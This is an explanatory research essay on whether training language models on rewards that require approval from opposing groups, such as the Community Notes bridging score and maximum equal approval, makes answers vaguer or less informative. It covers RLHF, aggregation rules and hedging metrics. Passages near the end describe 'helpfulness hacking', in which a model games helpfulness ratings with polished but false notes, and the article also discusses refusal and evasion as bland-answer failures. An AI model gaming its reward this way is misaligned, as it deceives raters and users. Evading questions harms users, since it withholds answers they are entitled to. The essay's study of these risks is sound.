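# Does optimizing AI answers for agreement across opposing groups make them say less?

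## Rewards built from the approval of opposing groups

An agreement-based reward is a score that is high only when people from groups that usually disagree all approve of a text. Developers can train a language model to score well, or have it write several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one. The best-known example is Community Notes, which the social network X (formerly Twitter) uses to add context to misleading posts. It shows a note widely only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. AI programs now also write notes, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chooses among its drafts using a model that predicts helpfulness. Researchers have built similar scores for statements meant to capture a divided group's common ground, and for testing whether chatbots answer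 political questions neutrally.

An answer can avoid objections from every side by using wording that all of them recognize as fair, or by saying very little. Which of these an agreement-based reward produces depends on how training works and on the exact scoring formula.

### How ratings change a model

A language model can answer any question in many ways, and it assigns each possible answer a probability. Training on human ratings shifts probability toward the answers people like. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

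A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer that nobody has rated yet. It usually starts out as a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each question and answer. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r to those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

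If two answers have equal scores, each should win 50% of comparisons. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. This becomes a problem when there are several groups, each with its own scores.

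The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This leaves the language model unchanged, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Over many rounds the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Pushed too far, this produces rubbish: Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and arrives at wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximize

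average reward − β × KL distance

KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original's. Each answer the new model writes has one probability under the new model and another under the original. KL distance is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats. At zero nats the two models behave identically. At three nats, a typical answer from the new model is about twenty times more probable than it was under the original. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from the original to increase its reward.

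Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs of answers that raters compared, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable training has made an answer.

For a given reward and β, DPO and penalized reinforcement learning have the same optimal model. It gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If answer A scores 0.1 above answer B and β is 0.1, A's odds against B improve by a factor of 2.7. If β is halved, the factor is 7.4. When β is small, a small but consistent difference in reward therefore produces a large change in the model's behavior, whatever the source of the difference.

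Training raises the proxy score, which stands in for the gold score. In practice, researchers measure the gold score with new human ratings or with a stronger model in place of the raters. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. With an agreement-based reward, the proxy score comes from the approval that a reward model predicts on each side, and the gold score comes from the approval that people on each side actually give, so neither score measures how much information an answer contains.

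### Turning each side's approval into one score

An ordinary reward model is trained on pooled ratings from everyone. To reward agreement, a developer needs a separate approval score for each person or group, and a formula, called an aggregation rule, that combines those scores into one.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a whole family of such rules. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. It then trained a reward model that takes in the question, one person's opinion and a draft statement, and predicts how far that person would agree with the draft. For each question a language model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model scored every draft for every member of the group, and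 the draft with the highest combined score won. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 16. The combining formula comes from welfare economics and has one adjustable setting, α, for how heavily inequality counts:

W = [(u_1^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_1 is the first person's predicted agreement, u_2 the second person's, and so on. At α = 0 the formula is the mean. As α grows, low scores get more weight. At α = 1 the formula is the nth root of the product of the scores, so it ranks drafts exactly as the product would. As α goes to infinity, the formula approaches the minimum, so a draft's score depends only on the person predicted to agree with it least.

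The same formula works with groups in place of individuals. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write it with p = 1 − α and a weight on each term, and note that nearly all earlier work on training with several rewards used only weighted averages. Under a weighted average, one group's enthusiasm can offset another's dislike. Xiong and Singh show how to train a model using the formula's other rules, including the worst-case rule, by breaking the task into a series of weighted-average problems that existing methods can solve.

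The minimum and the product make sense only if a given score means the same thing for both groups. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity. The assumption is mostly harmless for approval percentages, but it is a real problem for raw reward-model scores. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes no predictions, but it can change which group's score is lowest. It shifts every answer's mean by the same amount, so the ranking by mean stays the same.

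### The Community Notes model

Community Notes does not ask its raters which side they are on. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the algorithm when the system still went by that name, infer viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings. Volunteers mark notes as helpful (1) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

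The term μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of user u. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the note's bridging score, which measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to earn the label "currently rated helpful", and a note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful.

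The fitting procedure searches for small values that reproduce the known ratings, and it penalizes the intercepts five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). If only people at +1 on the viewpoint scale have rated a note, and they like it much more than they like most notes, either the note's intercept i_n or its viewpoint factor f_n could account for their enthusiasm. Because f_n has the smaller penalty, it takes five-sixths of the explained enthusiasm, and only one-sixth goes to i_n, the bridging score. Once people at −1 also call the note helpful, viewpoint no longer explains the ratings, so the intercept has to rise.

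The bridging score was first used to choose among finished notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for training as well. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and a program would compute the expected intercept from those predicted ratings. That intercept would be the reward for reinforcement learning.

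### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) suggested that when a chatbot answers a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray called this maximum equal approval.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea as maximum equal approval. Let s_1 and s_2 be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval selects the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap |s_1 − s_2|. If the frontier is continuous and runs from answers that please one side more to answers that please the other side more, it crosses the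 line of equal approval at exactly one point. A finite set of actual answers may not include one that both sides approve of equally, in which case the method selects the frontier answer that comes closest.

Without the frontier condition, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as ideal. Stray and colleagues apply the same reasoning to refusals, which may have no political slant but fail their test if another answer would win more approval from both sides.

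### One pair of answers under five rules

Suppose that 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of answer X, while 58% of each side approve of answer Y.

| Rule | Answer X (80% / 40%) | Answer Y (58% / 58%) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.58 | X |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.336 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.58 | Y |
| Community Notes intercept | 0.60 − baseline | 0.58 − baseline | X |
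| Maximum equal approval (smallest gap) | 0.40 | 0 | Y |

X has a slightly higher mean than Y, but even a moderate concern for inequality reverses the order. In the formula that Bakker and colleagues use, Y overtakes X at an α of about 0.6.

The Community Notes row assumes equal numbers of equally lenient raters at mirror-image positions on the viewpoint scale. The viewpoint factor then absorbs the whole gap between the sides, and the intercept is their average approval minus a baseline (μ plus the raters' leniency), apart from some shrinkage that affects X and Y alike. So the score ranks this pair just as the mean does, even though it is known for rewarding agreement. It corrects for an imbalance in the set of raters, but when the sides are equal in number, it doesn't also require them to approve equally. The threshold for showing a note adds a weaker form of that requirement. If the baseline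 were 0.3, a note would need average approval of 0.70 to reach 0.40, so even a note that everyone on one side approved of would need approval from 40% of the other. Neither X nor Y would reach the threshold.

Maximum equal approval and the minimum usually select the same answer, but they can differ when there are only a few answers to choose from. For example, one answer might have 70% approval from the first group and 50% from the second, while another has 48% and 51%. The 70/50 answer has the higher minimum. The 48/51 answer is also on the frontier, because its approval from the second group is one percentage point higher, and maximum equal approval selects it because the gap between the groups is smaller.

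The size of the margin matters as much as its direction once training begins. With β at 0.05, rewarding the mean would improve X's odds against Y by a factor of only 1.5, while rewarding the minimum would improve Y's odds against X by a factor of 37. The choice of rule may matter less in practice. When Bakker and colleagues compared several rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. However, their drafts already drew on the opinions of the people who would rate them, and choosing among 16 drafts is fairly weak optimization.

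### Why anyone wants such rewards

The main reason to seek approval from opposing groups is trust. Drawing on the study of conflict mediation, Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality keeps a source legitimate in the eyes of both sides. They would rather have some AI systems that nearly everyone trusts than a separate one for each hostile camp, though they leave room for other systems that openly take sides. They also limit the idea to disputes about values, so maximum equal approval would apply to whether to tax carbon but not to whether the climate is changing.

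Community Notes deals with disputed facts, and its appeal is that nobody has to appoint an official judge of them. Professional fact-checkers do that job now, but many people don't accept their verdicts. Wojcik and colleagues cite survey data in which about 70% of US Republicans expected fact-checkers to favor one side. Li and colleagues want a varied community of raters to be the judge, whether a person or an AI wrote the note.

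There is some evidence that this works, at least for notes that people write. Wojcik and colleagues compared their algorithm with a simple supermajority rule, which required 84% of raters to call a note helpful. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than those of the baselines, and Republicans about 10 points. People who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. The 41% comes from the survey that the team used to pick its algorithm, so it may overstate the effect. A later survey, with newer notes and a lower threshold than the one for public display, found a 26% reduction. Even this smaller effect is evidence against the idea that notes acceptable to both sides must be empty.

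But that algorithm only chose among notes that volunteers had already written. No model was trained to write notes that would score higher. Li and colleagues, who favor such training, expect that a naive version would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum". They give no experiment to support this prediction, and it cannot be tested from the formulas alone. Answer Y might win its 58% on each side by setting out both sides' best arguments in detail, or by being too general for anyone to object to, and every rule in the table would give it the same score either way. Do answers make fewer specific claims when developers optimize heavily for a reward that requires the approval of opposing groups? If so, is that because people on both sides really prefer such answers, or because the model that predicts their approval is wrong?

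## What counts as a low-content answer

People who call an AI system's answers "bland" may mean any of five things. The answers may be hedged, with words like "may" or "some argue" that weaken each claim. They may be vague, with so few specifics that they rule little out. They may omit the disputed part of the question and cover the rest in detail. They may be balanced, setting out each side's case. Or the system may refuse to answer, or return nothing.

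A low-content answer makes few specific claims relevant to the question, even if it is long, fluent and confident. A hedged, balanced answer can easily make many such claims.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" Here is one possible answer of each kind.

- Hedged: "Possibly. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 federal minimum wage might leave 1.3 million workers jobless in 2025, but that estimate was very uncertain, and the true number could have been lower or higher."
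- Vague: "The minimum wage shapes the lives of workers, the choices of employers and the health of the whole economy. A change in it brings real gains and real costs. Employers adjust, workers adapt and communities feel the results. Good policy respects everyone who earns a wage and everyone who pays one. It looks at the evidence as a whole, learns from experience and keeps both jobs and living standards in view."
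- Omitting the disputed part: "The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and has not changed since 2009. Many states set a higher one. A bill introduced in 2023 would raise the federal minimum in steps to $17."
- Balanced: "Economists who expect job losses can point to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated in 2019 that a $15 federal minimum wage would leave 1.3 million workers jobless in 2025. Economists who expect little effect can point to a 2024 review, in which the median of 72 published studies showed job losses canceling 13% of the potential gain in earnings. Studies published since 2010 tend to find effects closer to zero."
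- Refusal: "I can't give a view on political questions like this one."

The 1.3 million figure is the median estimate in *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes policy for the US Congress. The 13% figure comes from *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024), by Dube and Zipperer.

In a hand count, each word or phrase that weakens commitment is one hedge, but "estimated" doesn't count because it only describes the kind of figure. The prompt in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) is a good starting point for counting claims. Its instructions are to extract every fact-checkable claim with the context needed to check it, and to leave out anything obvious or widely known. In the table, a claim must also be about jobs to count as relevant.

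| Answer | Words | Hedges | Hedges per 100 words | Checkable claims | Relevant claims | Relevant claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 38 | 4 | 10.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Vague | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omitting the disputed part | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 71 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Refusal | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vague answer and the balanced one are the same length, but only the balanced one contains claims a reader could check. The vague answer also has no hedges, so a test that measured only hedging would give it a perfect score.

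To test reward models, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. One of their examples lists benefits of exercise: helping with weight, improving body composition, supporting health and enhancing well-being. Counting every assertion would give four claims, so only specific ones should count. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

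The answer that omits the disputed part has the most checkable claims of the five but no information about jobs. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this avoidance and distinguish it from refusal. In their example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the ages of the children who attend them. A grader has difficulty detecting omission from the text alone, because they need to know what the answer could have included. *Same question, different history* (2026) solves this for disputes over who deserves credit by checking whether each answer names the rival claimants. Only 4.6% of 75,896 answers left out every rival.

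The balanced answer makes three relevant claims, while the hedged one reports a single estimate of job losses. One-sided answers can also contain many claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one side of political issues, and a version of GPT-4o told to rely on information made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Fisher and colleagues warn that answers presenting every reasonable view tend to be wordy and may include irrelevant material just to cover everything.

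An answer can also be informative without taking a side. The scoring method in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) sorts sentences into three classes: facts and other people's views, the speaker's own stance, and filler. A hedged stance, as in "I would argue", still counts as a stance. The balanced answer above would score zero for stance because all its sentences state facts or other people's views.

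### When a hedge is accurate

The evidence on the minimum wage is uncertain. CBO's online tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, describes the size of the effects as very uncertain, because many studies find little or no effect on jobs and many others find substantial losses. Reviewers of this research also disagree. Dube and Zipperer conclude that most studies point to a fairly modest effect, while Neumark and Shirley find that US studies point more toward job losses.

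Presenting 1.3 million lost jobs as a settled fact would make the answer less hedged but worse. The words "very uncertain" are accurate, though "possibly", "might" and "could" mostly repeat them. A range would be better than any of these because it expresses the doubt and adds a specific claim. CBO gives a range with its estimates and says there is a two-thirds chance that the true effect lies inside it.

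More hedging is a fault only when it goes beyond what the evidence warrants, and a count of hedges can't show that by itself. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

Too little hedging is also a fault. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit for contested claims stated as settled fact. It assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges at least 67% of the time on contested topics, a threshold that would be hard to defend for every topic.

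A fairer test would compare the same model before and after training, on both settled and open questions. If hedging rose equally on both, the extra hedging would not reflect the strength of the evidence.

### Truthfulness and informativeness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of truthfulness, has a similar problem. It contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

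Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately, by whether an answer reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. They compare the two scores loosely to precision and recall. A search engine has high precision if most of what it returns is relevant, and high recall if it finds most of what is relevant. It can keep its precision high by returning very little.

Scoring answers for informativeness as well as truthfulness made a large difference. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, which means 37% were true but uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

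Lin and colleagues also found that changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected how often its answers were truthful, but not how often they were both truthful and informative. The prompts that raised truthfulness must have done so largely by producing more answers like "No comment". GPT-3 is long out of date, but the same thing can happen with any measure on which empty answers can score well, and an agreement-based reward may be one.

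TruthfulQA's standard for informativeness is too loose to settle what counts as a low-content answer, though. An answer only has to be potentially relevant to the question, so the vague answer about the minimum wage might well pass.

### The hedging score in Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a test that directly scores hedging on political topics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test, which gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. Another model then grades the replies on whether both sides got equally good help, whether the tested model refused, and how far each reply acknowledged opposing perspectives.

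The third grade is the hedging score. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* defines it on a scale from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for a reply so dominated by hedging that its position is hard to make out. Replies at 4 or 5 count as hedged. The grader combines opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats into one number. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) prints a version of the grading prompt in which level 4 can mean presenting several perspectives "with genuine consideration" and level 5 includes replies that are "overly balanced".

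This measure mixes up hedging and balance. The hedged answer about the minimum wage could get a 4 for its doubts, and the balanced answer could get a 4 for covering both sides, even though the hedged one has more than seven times as many hedges per 100 words. It is also unclear whether a high score is good. The term in the grading prompt is "hedging", but Anthropic reports the results as "opposing perspectives" and interprets a higher percentage as a model considering counterarguments more often. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%.

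Combining caveats and counterarguments makes more sense for the requests in Anthropic's test, many of which ask the model to argue for a position. In a persuasive essay, caveats and uninvited counterarguments both weaken the case the user asked for. But when the user asks a plain question, the other side's argument may be part of the answer.

Amayuelas and colleagues used the scale on 11 models and found that texts arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher for hedging than texts arguing for it. The difference does not show whether the models expressed more doubt or added more counterarguments. The team found both problems when it read 12 pairs on which two graders had disagreed about even-handedness. Some replies listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one, and others added disclaimers around the arguments.

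Anthropic measures refusal separately and tells the grader that a reply with caveats can still fully comply. But none of its three scores counts specific claims, and a grader can overlook their absence. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude gave such pairs lower scores.

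### Four measurements

Four numbers, taken together, keep these things apart:

- Hedges per 100 words.
- Claims per answer: the number of distinct, specific, checkable claims that are relevant to the question.
- Claim density: the number of those claims per 100 words.
- The share of questions left unanswered, because the system refused or returned nothing. An evasive reply counts as an answer with no relevant claims.

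Claims per answer and claim density need to be reported together, because padding lowers density without removing claims, and a one-line answer can have a very high density with only one claim. Some researchers use "density" for a simple count. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, measures claim density per conversation, so its figure depends on how much the AI writes. Constraining the AI in that study cut the average from about 37 claims to about 12.

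The share of questions left unanswered matters because averages over answers exclude refusals. A model that answered only half of all questions, with four claims per answer, would seem more informative than one that answered every question with three claims, even though it would average only two claims per question asked.

Language models can do most of the claim counting. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4o's counts and those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparing two sets of answers, but the totals could still be wrong, since a grader that always counted double would correlate perfectly. Their method counts checkable claims of any kind, so the test for relevance would have to be added and checked against human judgment.

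A model can also raise its claim count by making things up. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling one version of GPT-4o to rely on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. This trade-off may not be permanent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) applied the same instruction and counting method to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and found 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier study, with 95.7% of them accurate. Comparisons of claim counts should still report accuracy, so that a drop in false claims is not mistaken for a loss of information.

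## The argument that seeking shared approval favors saying less

Li and colleagues predicted that a language model trained only to maximize its estimated bridging score would reach "a safe, bland optimum." They expected AI-written notes to converge on a single "optimally inoffensive" style and crowd out the more expressive notes that people write.

This worry is mainly about sameness. Notes can share a dull style and still contain many dates and figures, so the prediction does not imply that they would make fewer claims. As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest giving extra reward to notes with an unusual style or a new angle in their framing or research. A note could get some of that bonus with fresh wording and no new facts.

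In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) raised an earlier version of this worry that relates more directly to content. They looked at how social media and other systems could promote material that improves relations between opposed groups. They consider approval from people with different viewpoints a promising signal, but warn that it might encourage shallow content, such as cat memes. A platform that promoted puppy videos, for example, would get more approval across political divides without improving political discussion.

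A chatbot can't get away with a puppy video when someone asks about the minimum wage. The equivalent would be an answer that stays on the subject and contains nothing that either side dislikes. Four premises, taken together, would make such answers the likely result of training on an agreement-based reward:

1. A specific, contested claim loses more approval on one side than it gains on the other.
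2. The model can produce answers without such claims.
3. The score does not reward information separately from approval.
4. Stronger optimization finds these answers more reliably.

This argument requires only that people dislike the other side's claims somewhat more than they like their own side's, not that they dislike information itself.

### A toy model

This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. Suppose an answer with no specific claims has an approval of 0.50 on each side. Adding a claim that both sides accept raises approval by 0.05 on each side. Adding a contested claim raises it by 0.05 on the side the claim supports and lowers it by 0.10 on the other. The answer's score is the lower of the two approvals.

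An answer with two shared claims scores 0.60. If it also includes one contested claim from each side, each side adds 0.05 for its own claim and subtracts 0.10 for the other side's, so the score drops to 0.55. Training on this score would remove the contested claims. But if each side subtracts only 0.03 for the other side's claim, the four-claim answer scores 0.62, higher than the two-claim answer.

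| Answer | Approval on each side if the cost is 0.10 | Score | Approval on each side if the cost is 0.03 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared claims | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two shared claims and one contested claim | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Two shared claims and one contested claim from each side | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.62 |

More generally, an answer with s shared claims and k contested claims from each side scores

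0.50 + 0.05s + k(g − c)

where g is what a contested claim gains on its own side and c is what it costs on the other. Contested claims raise the score if g is larger than c and lower it if g is smaller.

The toy model predicts that answers will drop contested specifics, but only those that would lower the score overall. It predicts that they will keep shared claims, because each one still raises the score. On the minimum wage, the highest-scoring answer might give the current rate and its history but leave out the disputed effect on jobs. Because such an answer could still contain many checkable claims, a researcher who counted every claim, relevant or not, could miss the loss or even find that answers had become more informative.

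The argument predicts vague answers only if we also assume that general statements please both sides a little and that space is limited. Even when the loss in approval from a contested claim is only 0.03, a pair of such claims takes two sentences and adds just 0.02 to the score. Two vague sentences that each added 0.02 on both sides would add 0.04. In a short answer, they would replace contested claims that would otherwise be worth including.

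A reward for average approval can also remove contested claims. If a contested claim lowers the opposing group's approval by 0.10, the mean and the minimum both rank the answer with only shared claims first. The two rules differ when the loss is 0.03. Adding one contested claim then raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.61 but lowers the minimum to 0.57. The minimum rises only when both contested claims are added, which gives the balanced answer a score of 0.62. Under the minimum, a process that improved an answer by adding one claim at a time would therefore stop at 0.60. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, so it can reach the balanced answer if the model sometimes writes both claims together.

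### The cost of a contested claim

Even supporters of agreement-based rewards accept that contested claims can lower approval. Stray and colleagues compare their measure, maximum equal approval, with an existing one that always improves when an answer covers more perspectives. Under their measure, adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval, and they consider capturing this trade-off an advantage. They also cite the "hostile media effect", a well-replicated finding that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. A fair summary of the opposing case could therefore lower approval more than its content warrants.

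There is evidence of a similar drawback on social media. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that ranking links by their appeal to people who normally disagree can raise the quality of the websites at the top, but can also push down links about controversial topics.

The parallel with chatbots is limited, though. A feed can replace a link about abortion with one about gardening, while a chatbot has to respond to the question it gets. Reward models are also usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, so a general dislike of the topic affects both answers and largely cancels out. Milli and colleagues' finding shows that contested subjects can be disfavored, but it doesn't show that contested claims are disfavored within an answer about one of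 those subjects.

The best objection to the premise is that a claim's effect on approval depends on how the answer presents it. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people can react positively to something they disagree with. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage may reject the claim that it would eliminate few jobs, but still approve of an answer that attributes the claim to particular economists and then gives the opposing evidence. The toy model leaves this out because it assumes that each claim lowers approval by a fixed amount. A claim that lowers approval by 0.10 on its own might lower it by only 0.03 next to a good argument from the reader's own side. In Stray and colleagues' survey, answers with a paragraph for each side did well with both, which suggests that this can happen.

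Bland wording may also earn less approval than expected. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested AI rewrites of partisan news and found that they could make people on the other side more receptive, but only if they addressed the ideological framing. Softening the language was not enough. If chatbot answers work the same way, replacing "will" with "may" would gain a model little approval. The finding is weaker evidence that omission fails to win approval, because a rewrite can change the framing by removing claims as well as by adding them.

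### Whether the model can leave such claims out

Some tasks leave little room for an answer without contested claims. A Community Note has to respond to a particular post, and often the disputed fact is the whole point of the note. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, describe three notes that won enough approval across viewpoints for X to show them:

- Lauren Boebert, a Republican member of Congress, implied that she deserved credit for a piece of legislation. The note said that she had voted against it and linked to the official record.
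- The Biden White House said that the country had gained 750,000 manufacturing jobs under his leadership. The note said that this was true compared with 2021, but that the gain was only 150,000 compared with 2020.
- A user with more than two million followers hinted that Covid vaccines were behind a rise in early-onset cancer. The note said that the study in question only covered the years up to 2019, before the vaccines existed.

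If the writers had left out the vote, the 150,000 jobs or the year 2019, raters would have had almost nothing to rate. Peng and Grimmelmann picked these notes as illustrations, so the notes show that specific corrections can win broad approval, but not how often they do.

Publishing no note at all is still a way to avoid contested claims in this setting. Peng and Grimmelmann quote Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, who said that the algorithm "basically means there is no fact-checking". They reply that a significant number of notes pass, even on vaccines and Covid. They and Mahadevan disagree about how many posts get a note, and a high bar could reduce that number without making any individual note less specific. The equivalent for a chatbot would be refusing more questions.

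Chatbots have much more freedom than note writers. A broad question such as "Is a higher minimum wage a good idea?" has many on-topic answers that contain nothing anyone disputes.

Even then, best-of-n sampling can only choose among drafts the model writes. If one draft in a thousand avoided every contested claim, a set of 16 drafts would include at least one such draft 1.6% of the time, and a set of 1,000 would 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common, although the KL penalty slows this. So this objection is stronger for weak optimization than for strong optimization, and stronger for corrections of particular falsehoods than for answers to open questions.

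### Whether approval already rewards information

People who rate an answer usually want to learn something from it, so an empty answer should lose approval on both sides even without a separate reward for information. Wojcik and colleagues hoped for this when they designed the Community Notes algorithm. They thought it could set better norms for discussion by rewarding content that was both informative and widely appreciated.

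Peng and Grimmelmann argue that this should work. They consider a false claim that one group tends to believe and another tends to doubt. A reply that only the believers like probably supports the claim, while one that only the doubters like may be correct but won't change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups like is likely to correct the claim, because the doubters approve, and to contain information that the believers find convincing.

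This argument depends on there being a falsehood to correct. Doubters have a good reason to reject a reply like "Readers should consult several sources", since it doesn't correct the falsehood. A question about values, such as whether the rich should pay more tax, may involve no falsehood that either side cares about, so both sides might accept a vague answer because it does them no harm. The argument is therefore stronger for fact-checking than for the political questions people ask chatbots.

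Developers can also build some reward for substance into the score. Miller and colleagues' AI writer chooses among its drafts using a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts how helpful a note is from whether it addresses the claims in the post and does so without giving an opinion. The team trained the model on the reasons raters select when they judge notes and on whether those notes succeeded. A draft that ignored the post's main claim should score badly. But addressing a claim with one fact might score as well as addressing it with three, so the model rewards relevance but not necessarily the amount of information.

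Raters can also penalize an omission only if they notice it. Someone who has never heard of an important study has no reason to mark an answer down for leaving it out. Committed partisans are more likely to notice gaps in their own side's case, because they already know it. Seeking approval from opposing groups may therefore help keep the arguments each side repeats most often in the answer, but do much less to keep evidence that is new to both.

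### What stronger optimization finds

Optimization favors whichever answers score highest, whether they say much or little. In the toy model, if the penalty for a contested claim is 0.03, stronger optimization would make the four-claim answer more common, and answers would become more informative. Research on reward-model overoptimization shows how selection can turn a small bias into a large one, but the direction of the bias depends on whether contested claims lose more points than they gain.

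Li and colleagues also warn about persuasive but inaccurate notes, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". If helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a model that maximizes them might learn to write polished notes that seem neutral but are false. As models get better at research, they could assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for human raters to spot.

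Such notes would be full of specific claims, so they would not be bland. The toy model allows for this, because a false claim that both sides believe adds the same 0.05 as a true one. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a related danger. People on the left and right may share a prejudice against some disadvantaged group, and content that appeals to that prejudice would win approval from both.

The same paper by Li and colleagues thus predicts both bland notes and detailed false ones from similar rewards. Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by counting the relevant claims in notes and checking their accuracy. If training makes notes blander, the number of claims should fall, whereas under helpfulness hacking it could stay the same or rise while accuracy falls. Both could happen in the same system on different topics, depending on whether the model can find claims that both sides will believe.

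### Why satisfying both sides might encourage factuality

Stray and colleagues expect maximum equal approval to push models toward factual answers. They reject the idea that a neutral AI never changes anyone's political views, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. If one side has better arguments, they think those arguments should persuade people.

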